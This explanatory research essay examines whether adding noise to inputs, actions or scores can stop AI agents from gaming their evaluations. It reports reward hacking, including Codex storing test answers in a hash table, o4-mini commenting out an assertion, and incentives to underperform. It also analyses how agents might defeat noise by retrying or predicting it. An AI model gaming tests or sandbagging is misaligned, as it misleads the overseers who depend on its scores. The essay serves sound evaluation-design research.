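# Can Noise Stop AI Agents from Gaming Their Evaluations?

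## Evaluations, loopholes and what noise might do to them

An evaluation of an AI agent turns the agent's behaviour into a score. The *agent* is the system under evaluation, for example a language model that writes, runs and corrects code on its own. The *evaluator* is the person or system that assigns the score, such as a suite of automatic tests, a classifier, a scoring rule or a second model acting as judge. Developers use these scores to compare models and also to train them. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common in the next version, even when that behaviour is not what the evaluation was meant to reward.

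A *loophole* is a set of behaviours that score well but that the evaluator does not want, and using one is an *exploit*. AI researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective "without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm turned the block upside down instead of stacking it.

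Noise is one possible remedy. If an exploit works only when every detail is exactly right, a little randomness might break it while barely affecting honest work. The idea comes from respected earlier work in the theory of algorithms, and whether it carries over to AI agents depends a good deal on where the randomness is added.

### A recent case

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents 30 large programming tasks. For each task, the agent can see and run one suite of tests, and the researchers keep a second suite hidden. The hidden tests combine the same features that the visible tests check one at a time. A program that meets the specification should pass both suites, so a gap between the two pass rates is a warning sign.

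In one run, OpenAI's agent Codex had to write a compiler for the programming language C. It produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the run, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, saved the outputs, and wrote a 2,900-line table that matched a hash of each program (a short fingerprint computed from its text) to the saved output. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program managing the run selected for higher visible scores, so it chose the table over the real compiler.

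We don't need to know what Codex "meant" to decide whether this was cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood. Its AI centre reviewed cheating in its own evaluations in 2025. Some models do seem to understand the evaluator's intent. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes systems that exploited bugs in scoring code and, when asked, disavowed that strategy.

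How often this happens varies widely. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most of the gap came from features that worked individually but failed together. The AI safety firm Gray Swan ran models through 25 scenarios designed to reveal reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the task in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A low rate is a good sign about the model tested, but the evaluation might still reward the next model for cheating.

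### Incentive compatibility

Mechanism design is the area of economics that studies how to write rules for participants who know things the rule-maker does not. Leonid Hurwicz introduced the idea of *incentive compatibility* in 1972, according to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on mechanism design. A set of rules is incentive compatible if every participant does best by reporting the truth. Similarly, an AI evaluation is incentive compatible if the agent gets its highest expected score by behaving as wanted.

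Few real evaluations meet that standard exactly, so a graded version is more useful. *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (2019) allows a participant to gain at most a fixed amount γ, in expectation, by misreporting. For an evaluation the condition reads, for every behaviour *b* open to the agent:

E[score of *b*] − E[score of the wanted behaviour] ≤ γ

With γ = 0 this is the exact definition again.

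Suppose a coding agent works on tasks that a test suite grades 0 or 1. When it works honestly, it passes 60% of the time, so its expected score is 0.6. The agent also has a loophole, say a table of stored answers, that passes every time. Exploiting it gains 0.4, so the evaluation satisfies the condition only for γ of 0.4 or more, which is a very weak guarantee on a scale from 0 to 1. The Codex case was similar, with the table scoring 0.97 on the visible tests and the real compiler 0.53. To remove the reward for the exploit in this example, noise or any other remedy must lower the exploit's expected score by at least 0.4 more than it lowers the expected score of honest work.

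What counts as an exploit depends on how the score is used afterwards. The coding agent case assumes that the agent gains from a higher score. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) models the opposite case, in which a high score on a capability test brings tighter restrictions later. There the agent may do best by underperforming, and its incentive to do so grows with the probability that the score becomes known.

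### Smoothed analysis and the simplex method

The reason to expect noise to have any effect comes from a puzzle about a much older optimizer, the simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947. It solves linear programs. A linear program is the problem of finding the largest value of some quantity, such as a factory's profit, subject to limits on materials, labour and so on, where all the relations are linear. The permitted solutions form a flat-faced solid with one dimension for each variable. The simplex method moves along the edges of this solid from corner to better corner until it can improve no further.

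In practice, the number of steps the simplex method takes grows roughly in line with the size of the problem, but in theory it can be impractically large. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty described a slightly squashed cube on which the method visits every corner, and a cube in 50 dimensions has about a million billion corners. Researchers have since found similar examples for almost every deterministic rule for choosing the next corner, but engineers kept using the method and did not run into them.

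Spielman and Teng set out to explain this in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* (2008, first version 2001) by comparing three ways of judging an algorithm. In the table, T(x) is the running time on input x, g is random noise drawn from a bell curve, and σ is the size of the noise relative to the input.

| Analysis | Quantity | Result for the simplex method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | the maximum of T(x) over all inputs x | exponential for almost every deterministic rule |
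| Average-case | the average of T(x) over random inputs x | polynomial, on inputs that look little like real ones |
| Smoothed | the maximum over x of the average of T(x + σg) | polynomial in the problem's size and 1/σ |

In smoothed analysis, an opponent picks the worst input it can find, a little random noise is added to that input, and then the algorithm's running time is measured. When σ, the size of the noise, is near zero, this is the same as worst-case analysis, and when σ is very large, the noise swamps the input and the result is an average case. For values in between, Spielman and Teng proved that no starting input is slow on average after the noise is added. They argued that because most real data contain some noise anyway, one would have to be unlucky to meet a slow input.

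A companion paper, also called *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, illustrates this with a plot of running time over all inputs, which is blurred before the highest remaining peak is measured. Blurring nearly erases a tall, thin spike, but a broad plateau would remain.

The first bound was polynomial, but it grew with the 86th power of the number of constraints. In *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, Bach and Huiberts (2025) lowered the bound to about σ^(−1/2) · d^(11/4) · (log n)^(7/4) steps for d variables and n constraints, and showed that the dependence on σ is essentially the best possible. They write that such results are usually taken to mean that slow inputs depend on "very brittle small-scale structures" that random error destroys.

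That reading has limits, because even a large amount of noise achieves nothing if it misses the structure that causes the bad case. Typically fewer than one in a thousand entries of a practical linear program are non-zero, but Spielman and Teng's noise fills in every zero. Bach, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, point out that if the noise leaves the zeros alone, the simplex method still takes exponential time on the Klee–Minty cube under one standard rule for choosing corners, even when the noise is not small.

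### Are exploits contrived inputs too?

In this analogy, the agent takes the opponent's place and the score replaces the running time. The hope is that an exploit would be a contrived behaviour that scores well while similar behaviours score badly. Noise would average the scores of similar behaviours, so honest work, which scores reasonably well over a broad range of behaviours, would come out on top.

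Codex's table fits this description almost perfectly. Adding a comment to one of the test programs changes its hash, so the lookup fails, while a real compiler ignores the comment and produces the same output. In another case from NIST, however, OpenAI's model o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an assertion fail. An assertion is a line that stops the program if some condition does not hold. The model turned the line into a comment, and the tests passed. No small change to the test inputs brings that check back. This loophole is a plateau, and the analogy with the simplex method gives no reason to think that blurring would remove it.

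Bad inputs are a concern even when they are rare, because an agent in training gains from every exploit it finds and may search for a long time. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) notes that constructing a hard input for algorithms like simplex is difficult enough to justify its own research paper. Ordinary users of linear programming have no wish to find one. Smoothed analysis already allows for a deliberate search, because it assumes an opponent that chooses the worst input it can. The protection comes from bad inputs being brittle and from the noise arriving after the opponent's choice. An agent that can see the random draw before it acts is therefore a stronger opponent than the one in the theorem.

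Haghtalab and colleagues study a more general version of the game, in which the opponent picks a probability distribution over inputs but cannot put too much probability on any small set of them. They call such a distribution sigma-smooth, and their sigma is a different quantity from the noise size above. Their opponent may also adapt to everything that has happened so far, which makes it closer to an AI agent that learns from its earlier scores.

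### Where the randomness enters

In the simplex story the noise always falls on the input. An evaluation offers more choice. For the coding agent and its test suite, randomness can enter in four places:

- The agent's actions or inputs. The test programs change slightly before they reach the agent's code, or the agent's own edits take effect with small errors. Noise here can knock the agent out of the loophole it was aiming for.
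- The score. The agent's behaviour goes through untouched, but the tests sometimes return the wrong verdict. The loophole stays exactly where it was, and only the payment for using it becomes uncertain. Experiments that train language models with imperfect checkers bear on this case.
- The choice of scoring rule. The evaluator has several test suites, or several ways of weighting them, and draws one after the agent has finished. A behaviour that exploits one suite may fail another.
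- The choice of what to check. The evaluator inspects a random sample of the work closely, and the agent cannot tell in advance which pieces the sample will contain.

Whether noise removes the reward for an exploit depends on where the noise is added. Smoothed analysis applies most directly to noise in the inputs. A proof about noisy inputs implies nothing about noisy scores, and a random inspection can catch a broad loophole that small perturbations would leave intact.

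Noise can also be classified by its source. *Environmental noise* is randomness that neither side chose, such as measurement error or a test that occasionally fails because the machine is busy. *Injected randomness* is added on purpose by the evaluator. Spielman and Teng's explanation relied on environmental noise, but Bach, Black and colleagues observed that every major modern simplex solver injects small random perturbations, roughly as large as the errors it already tolerates. They proved a polynomial bound for a version of the simplex method that does this, without Spielman and Teng's assumption of noise in the constraint matrix.

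Injected randomness has a similar advantage for an evaluator. Its size and shape are known, whereas someone who relies on environmental noise has to show that the noise falls where the loophole is. Either kind can also hurt honest work. In one standard test problem that Bach, Black and colleagues discuss, random changes of 0.1% to the coefficients of a single constraint made the original solution violate that constraint by 150% on average. Honest code can be just as sensitive, since one wrong character may stop a good program from running.

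## How much of a loophole survives when the agent's actions are noisy

When an agent's actions are noisy, the evaluator scores a slightly and randomly shifted version of the behaviour the agent chose. For example, a robot arm may aim for one position and stop a few millimetres away. An exploit works only if the shifted behaviour still falls inside the loophole, and the chance of that depends on how large the loophole is and how widely the noise spreads.

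### The basic bound

To measure how well an opponent can aim, Haghtalab and colleagues compare it with blind chance. Let U(A) be the probability that a behaviour drawn uniformly from all possible behaviours falls in a set A. Let μ(A) be the probability that the agent's behaviour falls in A once the noise has acted. The distribution μ is σ-smooth if, for every set A,

μ(A) ≤ U(A) / σ

The agent is a stronger opponent when σ is smaller. With σ = 1, it cannot aim at all. With σ = 0.01, it can make a set at most 100 times as likely as chance would, and this limit disappears as σ approaches zero.

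Now let A be a loophole, and write δ for its probability under the uniform distribution. The definition immediately gives

probability of hitting the loophole ≤ δ / σ

Haghtalab and colleagues wrote about online algorithms, not exploits, so applying their definition to loopholes is a deduction. It follows directly because the definition covers every set, and a loophole is a set. The base distribution need not be uniform, as long as it stays fixed.

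If a loophole has δ = 0.0001 and the noise has σ = 0.01, the agent hits the loophole at most 1% of the time. If the exploit scores 1 and a miss scores 0, aiming for the loophole scores at most 0.01 on average, far below the 0.6 for honest work. If every miss instead scored as well as honest work, the agent would average at most 0.99 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.604. The evaluation would then be approximately incentive compatible with γ = 0.004, compared with γ = 0.4 without noise. Both cases assume that honest work still scores 0.6 under the same noise.

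The bound easily becomes uninformative. With σ = 0.0001 and the same loophole, it equals 1, which no probability can exceed anyway. With δ = 0.2 and σ = 0.01, it equals 20. The exploit might still fail in these cases, but the bound is no evidence that it will.

AI safety researchers already use the same inequality for agents whose aim is deliberately limited. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer*, an agent that picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of some base distribution, such as the actions a human might take. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that such an agent takes any action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, so q has the same role as σ. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) states that an agent choosing from the top 10% therefore causes at most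 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution.

Carey shows that this guarantee holds only if there is a limit to how much the score can understate how good an action is, though the score may overstate it. Without that limit, a few unexpectedly good actions could hide very harmful ones in the average over the human demonstrations. In three simulated tasks with flawed rewards, Carey's quantilizers did better on the true goal than learners trained to maximize the reward. One of those learners, a hopping robot that earned its reward by leaning forward, leaned until it fell over. But quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, and did somewhat worse in the other two.

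### Comparing widths

The bound is easier to picture when the noise has a definite width. In *Online Learning*, Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011) consider an opponent who picks a point between 0 and 1, which uniform noise then shifts. They call infinitely precise aim "an unreasonable assumption on the power of a real-world opponent".

If the noise has width w, the final point is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval of length w around the agent's choice. A loophole of length l covers at most l of that interval, so the agent hits it with probability at most l/w. This is the general bound with δ = l and σ = w. For a loophole of length 0.001 and noise of width 0.1, the maximum probability is 1%, which the agent achieves by aiming at the loophole's centre.

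Rakhlin and colleagues prove that exponentially small noise is enough for a learner to keep up with such an opponent, but noise that small would not stop an exploit. Halving the noise width w doubles the agent's chance of hitting the loophole, until the noise is narrower than the loophole and the agent never misses.

Researchers have made a similar assumption about people in *strategic classification*, the study of decision rules that people try to game by changing their own features. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) adds noise to the point each person aims for, an idea from smoothed analysis. The best acceptance threshold is then less strict than it would be if people aimed perfectly, and it approaches that stricter threshold as the noise shrinks to zero.

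### Slabs and boxes

Most behaviour takes more than one number to describe. Suppose a behaviour takes ten, each between 0 and 1, and each has independent uniform noise of width 0.1. The noise then fills a ten-dimensional box of volume 0.1¹⁰, so σ is one ten-billionth.

A box-shaped loophole with sides of 0.001 works only if all ten numbers are right, so the agent hits it with probability at most (0.001/0.1)¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰, which matches the general bound. If the loophole is a thin slab instead, only one number has to be right to within 0.001, and the agent hits it 1% of the time, just as in one dimension. The general bound for the slab is 0.001 divided by one ten-billionth, or ten million. Since no probability can exceed 1, that bound is useless, and someone relying on σ alone would wrongly conclude that the noise gives no protection.

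Exploits in code often depend on only a small part of the program. When o4-mini commented out an assertion, that one edit was enough, and the rest of the program could be almost anything.

A better measure for slabs is *directional smoothness*, which *Smoothed Online Learning for Prediction in Piecewise Affine Systems* (Block, Simchowitz and Tedrake, 2023) uses for robots and other systems whose behaviour jumps at a boundary. Directional smoothness limits the probability of landing within a distance r of any flat surface to r/σ_dir. For bell-curve noise with standard deviation s, the chance of landing in a slab of thickness l is at most about 0.4 × l/s in any number of dimensions, but ordinary σ shrinks exponentially as dimensions are added.

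*Efficient and Near-Optimal Smoothed Online Learning for Generalized Linear Functions* (2022) points out that directional smoothness can be useful even when σ is zero. For example, if noise moves a point in three-dimensional space exactly one centimetre in a random direction, the point always lands on a spherical shell that has no volume, so σ is zero. Yet the point lands in any given slab 0.1 millimetres thick at most 0.5% of the time. If the loophole were the shell itself, however, every attempt would land in it.

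Noise therefore protects against particular shapes of loophole. Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025), in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, build a theory on this idea by limiting how much probability an opponent can put on the regions that matter for the problem, rather than on every possible set. For classifiers with a flat boundary, they show that whether learning is possible depends only on one-dimensional projections of the opponent's distributions. A designer can borrow the approach by listing the kinds of loophole the evaluation might have and working out the hit probability for each.

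### Wide loopholes, and many narrow ones

Noise narrower than a loophole does not reduce the loophole's value at all, because the agent can aim for the middle and land inside every time. Carey's list of exploits includes simulated creatures that evolved to walk fast by growing large legs and falling over. Small errors in the design would hardly matter there, since slightly shorter legs would work nearly as well. Other simulated creatures gained free energy from imprecision in the simulator's numerical integration. Those exploits probably needed more exact conditions, so noise would have been more likely to disrupt them.

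An agent that can choose between exploits will switch to wider ones as the noise grows, because noise disrupts them less. An evaluator who sees the old exploit disappear might then wrongly conclude that the noise has stopped the gaming.

Several narrow loopholes can also add up to a wide one, because the δ in the bound is the total probability of all unwanted behaviours that score well. With 100 loopholes of probability 0.0001 each and σ = 0.01, the bound is back to 1. The agent can aim at all of them if they lie close together, but if they lie far apart it can aim at only a few at once, and the true figure is lower.

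### The best of many attempts

The bound applies to a single attempt. If each attempt independently hits a loophole with probability p, the chance of at least one hit in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 1%, this is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 99.996% after 1,000. An evaluator who keeps only the best of 1,000 scores will therefore almost certainly pick an exploit. Averaging the scores still protects the evaluator, because exploits make up only about 1% of the average.

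Retrying helps honest work too. If each honest attempt had an independent 60% chance of success, ten attempts would almost always be enough, and the agent would not need the loophole. The danger is in tasks that the agent cannot do honestly, or where its honest score stays at 0.6 no matter how often it tries.

*Best-of-N sampling* is a common version of this problem. A program draws N responses from a language model and keeps the one scored highest by a reward model, a second model trained to predict quality. This makes any response at most N times as likely as in a single draw, so σ is 1/N in the terms used here. Sriraman and Block (2026) use this limit to bound the resulting loss in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. One part of their bound grows in proportion to N times the reward model's error rate, and they identify this part with reward hacking.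 Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) tested best-of-N on the school mathematics problems of the GSM8K benchmark in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. They found that accuracy first rose with N and then fell, while the reward model's scores stayed high.

Sriraman and Block propose picking at random from the top 1/M of the N sampled responses instead of taking the best one. No response is then more than M times as likely as in a single draw, however large N is. This is the quantilizer again, with q = 1/M. If a single draw from the model has a 0.0001 probability of being an exploit, the chance of returning one when picking from the top 1% is at most 1%, even with a million draws.

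### Agents that correct the noise or control it

Noise protects an evaluation only if it is added after the agent chooses its action. In the game that Rakhlin and colleagues analyse, both players see each perturbation before the next round, but only after it has taken effect. Block and colleagues explicitly state the same requirement for their robots, where the smoothness condition has to hold given everything that has happened so far.

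Many agents can act again after noise alters an action. If a random error corrupts an edit, a coding agent can read the file and repair it, and a robot arm that has drifted can move back. Only the noise that remains after the last correction matters. If an agent can also check whether it has reached the loophole, and submits only when it has, it effectively submits the best of many attempts, and the evaluator doesn't see the others.

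Noise that repeats gives even less protection. Suppose a simulator with a fixed random seed always pushes the agent 3 millimetres to the left. After a few attempts the agent can aim 3 millimetres to the right. The push may look random to the designer, but once the agent can predict it, σ is effectively zero.

Sometimes the agent itself produces the noise. A language model writes by drawing each *token*, a word or part of a word, from a probability distribution, so its behaviour varies even on the same task. Training can remove this variation, so it isn't dependable protection. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent's *entropy*, a measure of how spread out the distribution is, fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. This happens through a feedback loop in which training makes successful choices more likely, which concentrates the distribution, and the agent then tries fewer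 alternatives.

Entropy, the randomness of a model's choices, commonly falls during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains models on scores from automatic checks. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that the main cause is tokens in responses that score better than expected. A successful exploit also scores better than expected, so training would probably make it more reliable. Developers can make the model's choices more random by raising the *sampling temperature*, but according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), this only postpones the fall in entropy.

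### Discrete actions

So far the noise has moved the agent to a nearby point, but many actions have no nearby points. A coding agent, for example, either deletes a line or leaves it in. σ-smoothness is still defined on a finite set of actions, where the uniform distribution gives each action the same probability. But realistic noise often leaves most of the probability on the intended action.

Suppose the agent can choose among a million edits, and 5% of the time an error replaces its choice with a random one, so the intended edit still goes through 95% of the time. For this noise, σ is just over one millionth, and if the loophole is a single edit, δ is one millionth. The bound is then 95%, which is correct but offers almost no protection.

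Noise of this kind disrupts long sequences more than short ones. An exploit that needs 50 exact edits in a row, with no chance to repair any of them, succeeds with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. An honest program with the same requirements has the same chance. In this setting, noise favours solutions that are short or tolerate errors, whether or not they are honest.

### What the blur costs

The same calculation applies to honest work that needs precision. The table shows the expected score when the agent aims for the centre of each target. A loophole of width 0.001 scores 1, honest work scores 0.6, and everything else scores 0. Tolerant honest work succeeds anywhere in a range of width 0.05, while precise honest work must land in a range of width 0.001.

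| Width of the noise | Exploit | Tolerant honest work | Precise honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.06 | 0.0012 |

Honest work that tolerates imprecise actions overtakes the exploit at a low level of noise, and it keeps its full score until the noise is wider than the range of actions that earn it. The best noise width here is 0.05, the widest that doesn't lower the honest score. Any more noise lowers both scores by the same proportion, so honest work still scores higher. Honest work that requires precise actions never overtakes the exploit at any noise level, because its range is no wider than the loophole and it scores less.

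Darts shows the same effect without any cheating. The treble 20 is worth 60 points but is a small target. *Where to stand when playing darts?* (2020) calculates the best aim for a player whose darts land uniformly within a disc around the chosen point. Every dart can hit the treble 20 if the disc's radius is under about 4 millimetres. With a larger disc, some darts miss and the average score falls.

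In *A Statistician Plays Darts*, Tibshirani, Price and Taylor map the expected score for each place a player could aim, given the player's accuracy. The treble 20 is not always the best target. A player accurate to about 25 millimetres should aim for the treble 19, and one accurate only to 60 millimetres should aim below and to the left of the centre. If the treble 20 stood for skilled honest work, noise would drive the agent away from it.

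More noise can sometimes raise the score. *Where to stand when playing darts?* finds that the average score with the best aim starts to rise again once the noise radius passes 33.6 millimetres. An evaluator should therefore calculate or measure the effect of each noise level rather than assume that the reward for an exploit falls steadily as the noise grows.

### Trembling hands

Game theorists have used small mistakes to rule out behaviour since 1975, when Reinhard Selten introduced *trembling-hand perfect equilibrium*. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Selten asked which equilibria survive if every player has a tiny probability of playing any other strategy by mistake. In this standard example, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

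| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Down | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |

Both Up/Left and Down/Right are Nash equilibria. Suppose the column player means to play Right but slips to Left with probability ε. The row player then gets 2 − ε from Up and only 2 − 2ε from Down, so Down is no longer the best choice, however small ε is, and this eliminates Down/Right. Up/Left remains an equilibrium because Up and Left are still the best choices when the other player slips with a small probability.

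The equilibrium that survives gives each player a payoff of 1, down from 2 in the one that disappears. Trembles select strategies that still do well when someone makes a mistake, which are not always the ones a designer would want. In an evaluation, a wide loophole would survive the noise just as honest work does.

Selten's trembles differ from noisy actions in two ways. They shrink towards zero, so they can only break ties or near-ties, but overcoming an exploit that scores 0.4 more than honest work takes noise that stays above a certain size. Trembles also affect a player's choice through the other player's mistakes, while the noise in this section affects the agent's own actions.

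The results also depend on which mistakes are likely. In 1978 Roger Myerson proposed a stricter version, *proper equilibrium*, in which mistakes that lower a player's payoff a lot are much rarer than mistakes that lower it a little. That seems a reasonable assumption for a capable agent, which would probably take more care when it has more to lose. If so, noise measured on routine tasks would overstate the noise when the agent is aiming for a valuable exploit.

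### Questions for the designer

Before claiming that environmental noise protects an evaluation, a designer needs answers to these questions:

- How likely is the loophole under a base distribution fixed in advance? Uniformly random text is a poor base for programs, because it makes honest programs vanishingly rare as well. Outputs from earlier agents are better. If 30,000 independent samples contain no exploit, δ is below 0.0001 with about 95% confidence, but only for exploits that the designer can recognize.
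- How wide is the noise in the direction where the loophole is narrow? Repeating the same intended action many times and recording where it lands gives an estimate. Noise in other directions does not count.
- Can the agent see, predict or undo the noise before its behaviour becomes final? If it can, only the error left after its last correction matters.
- How many attempts does the agent get, and does the evaluator keep the average or the best? The count should include attempts that the agent makes privately and discards.
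- Does any of the noise come from the agent itself? If so, the designer has to measure it again after training.
- What does honest work score under the same noise? The condition for incentive compatibility compares two noisy scores, so an estimate of the exploit's score alone cannot settle it.

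## What changes when the noise is in the score

When the noise is in the score, the agent still exploits the loophole every time it tries to. Noise can only change the score the agent gets for doing so, and often changes it less than one might expect.

### The averaging identity

Let S(x, ω) be the score of behaviour x when the random draw comes out as ω. The agent does not see ω before it acts, and its choice does not affect the draw. Write m(x) for the average of S(x, ω) over all draws. An agent that maximizes its expected score looks for the x with the highest

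E[S(x, ω)] = m(x)

The right-hand side contains no randomness, so the agent behaves as it would if the evaluator replaced the random score with the fixed score m(x). Noise removes the incentive to exploit only if it changes the mean scores enough to put honest work ahead. Noise that averages to zero for every behaviour does not change what the agent prefers, however large the noise is.

Noise in the agent's actions can meet this condition because it averages the exploit's score with the scores of nearby behaviours, which noise in the score does not do.

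Two scoring schemes are equivalent in this sense only if their means agree for every behaviour the agent might reach. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested a case where the means agree only at the start. They trained a language model on logic puzzles that ask whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. Answering "yes" without proof earned a fixed reward, even when it was a bluff. Answering "no" earned a larger reward if a checker accepted the model's evidence. In a control condition, a lottery rewarded "no" at random, with probability equal to the model's initial success rate.

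Both schemes gave the same average reward at the start, when an honest "no" received 95% as much as a bluff. All four runs with the checker moved towards bluffing and then recovered, ending 68–85% honest on the puzzles where the right answer was "no". All four lottery runs collapsed into bluffing. The checker's average reward rose as the model's evidence improved, but the lottery's did not.

### Random flips

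Suppose that, without noise, a test suite would pass a behaviour with probability c. Noise turns a failure into a pass with probability a, the *false-positive rate*, and a pass into a failure with probability b, the *false-negative rate*. The recorded passes are the real passes that survive plus the failures that flip:

recorded pass rate = c(1 − b) + (1 − c)a = a + (1 − a − b)c

Here a and b describe errors relative to the suite's noiseless verdict, which may be wrong about the work. The coding agent's stored answers always pass the suite, so their c is 1, while its honest work has a c of 0.6.

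| a | b | Fails every test (c = 0) | Honest work (c = 0.6) | Stored answers (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

As long as a + b is below 1, a higher c gives a higher recorded rate, so the ranking doesn't change. With 20% flips each way, the exploit still scores higher than honest work, 0.80 to 0.56. When a + b equals 1, the score carries no information. When a + b is above 1, the exploit scores lower than honest work, but an agent that fails every test scores higher than both.

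With 20% flips, the exploit's lead shrinks from 0.4 to 0.24, and the lead of honest work over complete failure shrinks by the same factor, from 0.6 to 0.36. Multiplying every score by 0.6 would shrink both leads by the same amount. The exploit's smaller lead matters for incentive compatibility only if exploiting has some other disadvantage for the agent, such as a risk of punishment, that is worth between 0.24 and 0.4.

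To remove the reward for the exploit, the flips would have to lower its score more than they lower the score of honest work. If honest work scores 0.56, the suite must reject the stored answers more than 44% of the time. An evaluator who can do that already has a fairly good way to detect stored answers.

The result holds whatever the agent's attitude to risk, because a single verdict has only two values and any agent that wants to pass prefers the higher chance of passing. The exploit also remains the better option when the agent has to reach a pass mark. Suppose the agent earns a certificate by passing at least nine of ten tasks. If each verdict has a 20% chance of being flipped, the exploit's chance of earning the certificate falls from 100% to 38%, and honest work's chance falls from 4.6% to 2.7%.

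Flips can even create a new loophole. A program that fails every test has a 20% chance of being recorded as a pass. If the agent may submit it ten times and any pass counts, the chance of at least one pass rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

### How many attempts the agent needs

Flips do make it harder to learn which behaviour scores better. Suppose the agent tries each behaviour n times and compares the pass rates. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is

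√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

By the usual 95% standard, the difference stands out from chance when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Solving for n gives

n = 1.96² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Without noise, the rates are 1.0 and 0.6, so n = 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.16, or about 6 attempts each. With 20% flips, the rates fall to 0.80 and 0.56, so n = 3.84 × 0.4064 / 0.0576, or about 27 attempts each.

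The normal approximation is rough for samples this small, and with these numbers of attempts the agent would notice the difference only about half the time. To notice it 80% of the time, the agent needs about 12 attempts without noise and 55 with it. At both detection rates, noise multiplies the number of attempts needed by a little under five. That could matter to an agent with ten attempts, but a training run may score more than 100,000 attempts.

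### Errors that repeat

So far the noise has been *resampled*, meaning each attempt gets a fresh random error. A *persistent error* is the same every time a given behaviour is scored. Repeating the attempt doesn't average it out, because it is part of the mean m(x).

Suppose an agent could write 500 different wrong programs, and the evaluator wrongly accepts 1% of wrong work. If the errors are resampled, every wrong program scores 0.01 on average and none is worth pursuing. If they are persistent, about five programs score 1 every time, and the chance of at least one such program is above 99%. A quality check that reports only the overall error rate would give 1% in both cases.

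Weak test suites mostly make persistent errors. A wrong program that passes because no test covers its bug will pass again when the tests are rerun. Errors are also persistent if an evaluator generates them at random once and then reuses them.

### Training on randomly flipped verdicts

Experiments with RLVR, which trains models on automatic checks, show how the identity applies in practice. Many of them use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same task, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. How strongly training changes an answer's likelihood depends on its *advantage*, which is its score minus the group's average, usually divided by the spread of scores in the group.

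Subtracting the average cancels the constant a in the flip formula. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that this leaves a learning signal scaled by J = 1 − a − b, known as Youden's index.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this scaling does over a whole training run. In the simplest version of their model, the probability p of a bad answer changes at the rate

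dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only J can be negative, so it alone decides the direction. If J is positive, bad answers die out. If J is zero, nothing changes on average, and if J is negative, bad answers take over. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on Python tasks and found the same boundary at J = 0.

Noise therefore slows training but doesn't change where it ends up, as long as J stays positive. At J = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps. False negatives make the slowdown worse late in training, because with them the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/t instead of 1/t². Cutting the error tenfold then takes ten times as long, instead of about three times.

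This robustness is bad news for anyone hoping to use noise against exploits. In Rad and colleagues' model, a "bad" answer is one that the noiseless verdict would reject. If that verdict comes from a flawed test suite, the stored answers count as good, and training moves towards them just as reliably.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much random noise in training lowers a model's performance. They trained Qwen3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Each time a task came up, they chose at random, with some probability, whether to invert every test result for the whole group of answers. They always measured the trained model with correct tests. Training without noise raised its score from 0.487 to 0.890. At the noise levels they tried up to 20%, the score stayed within one percentage point of 0.890.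 It was about two points lower at 30% noise and dropped substantially at 40%.

The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the experiment does not establish a safe level of noise.

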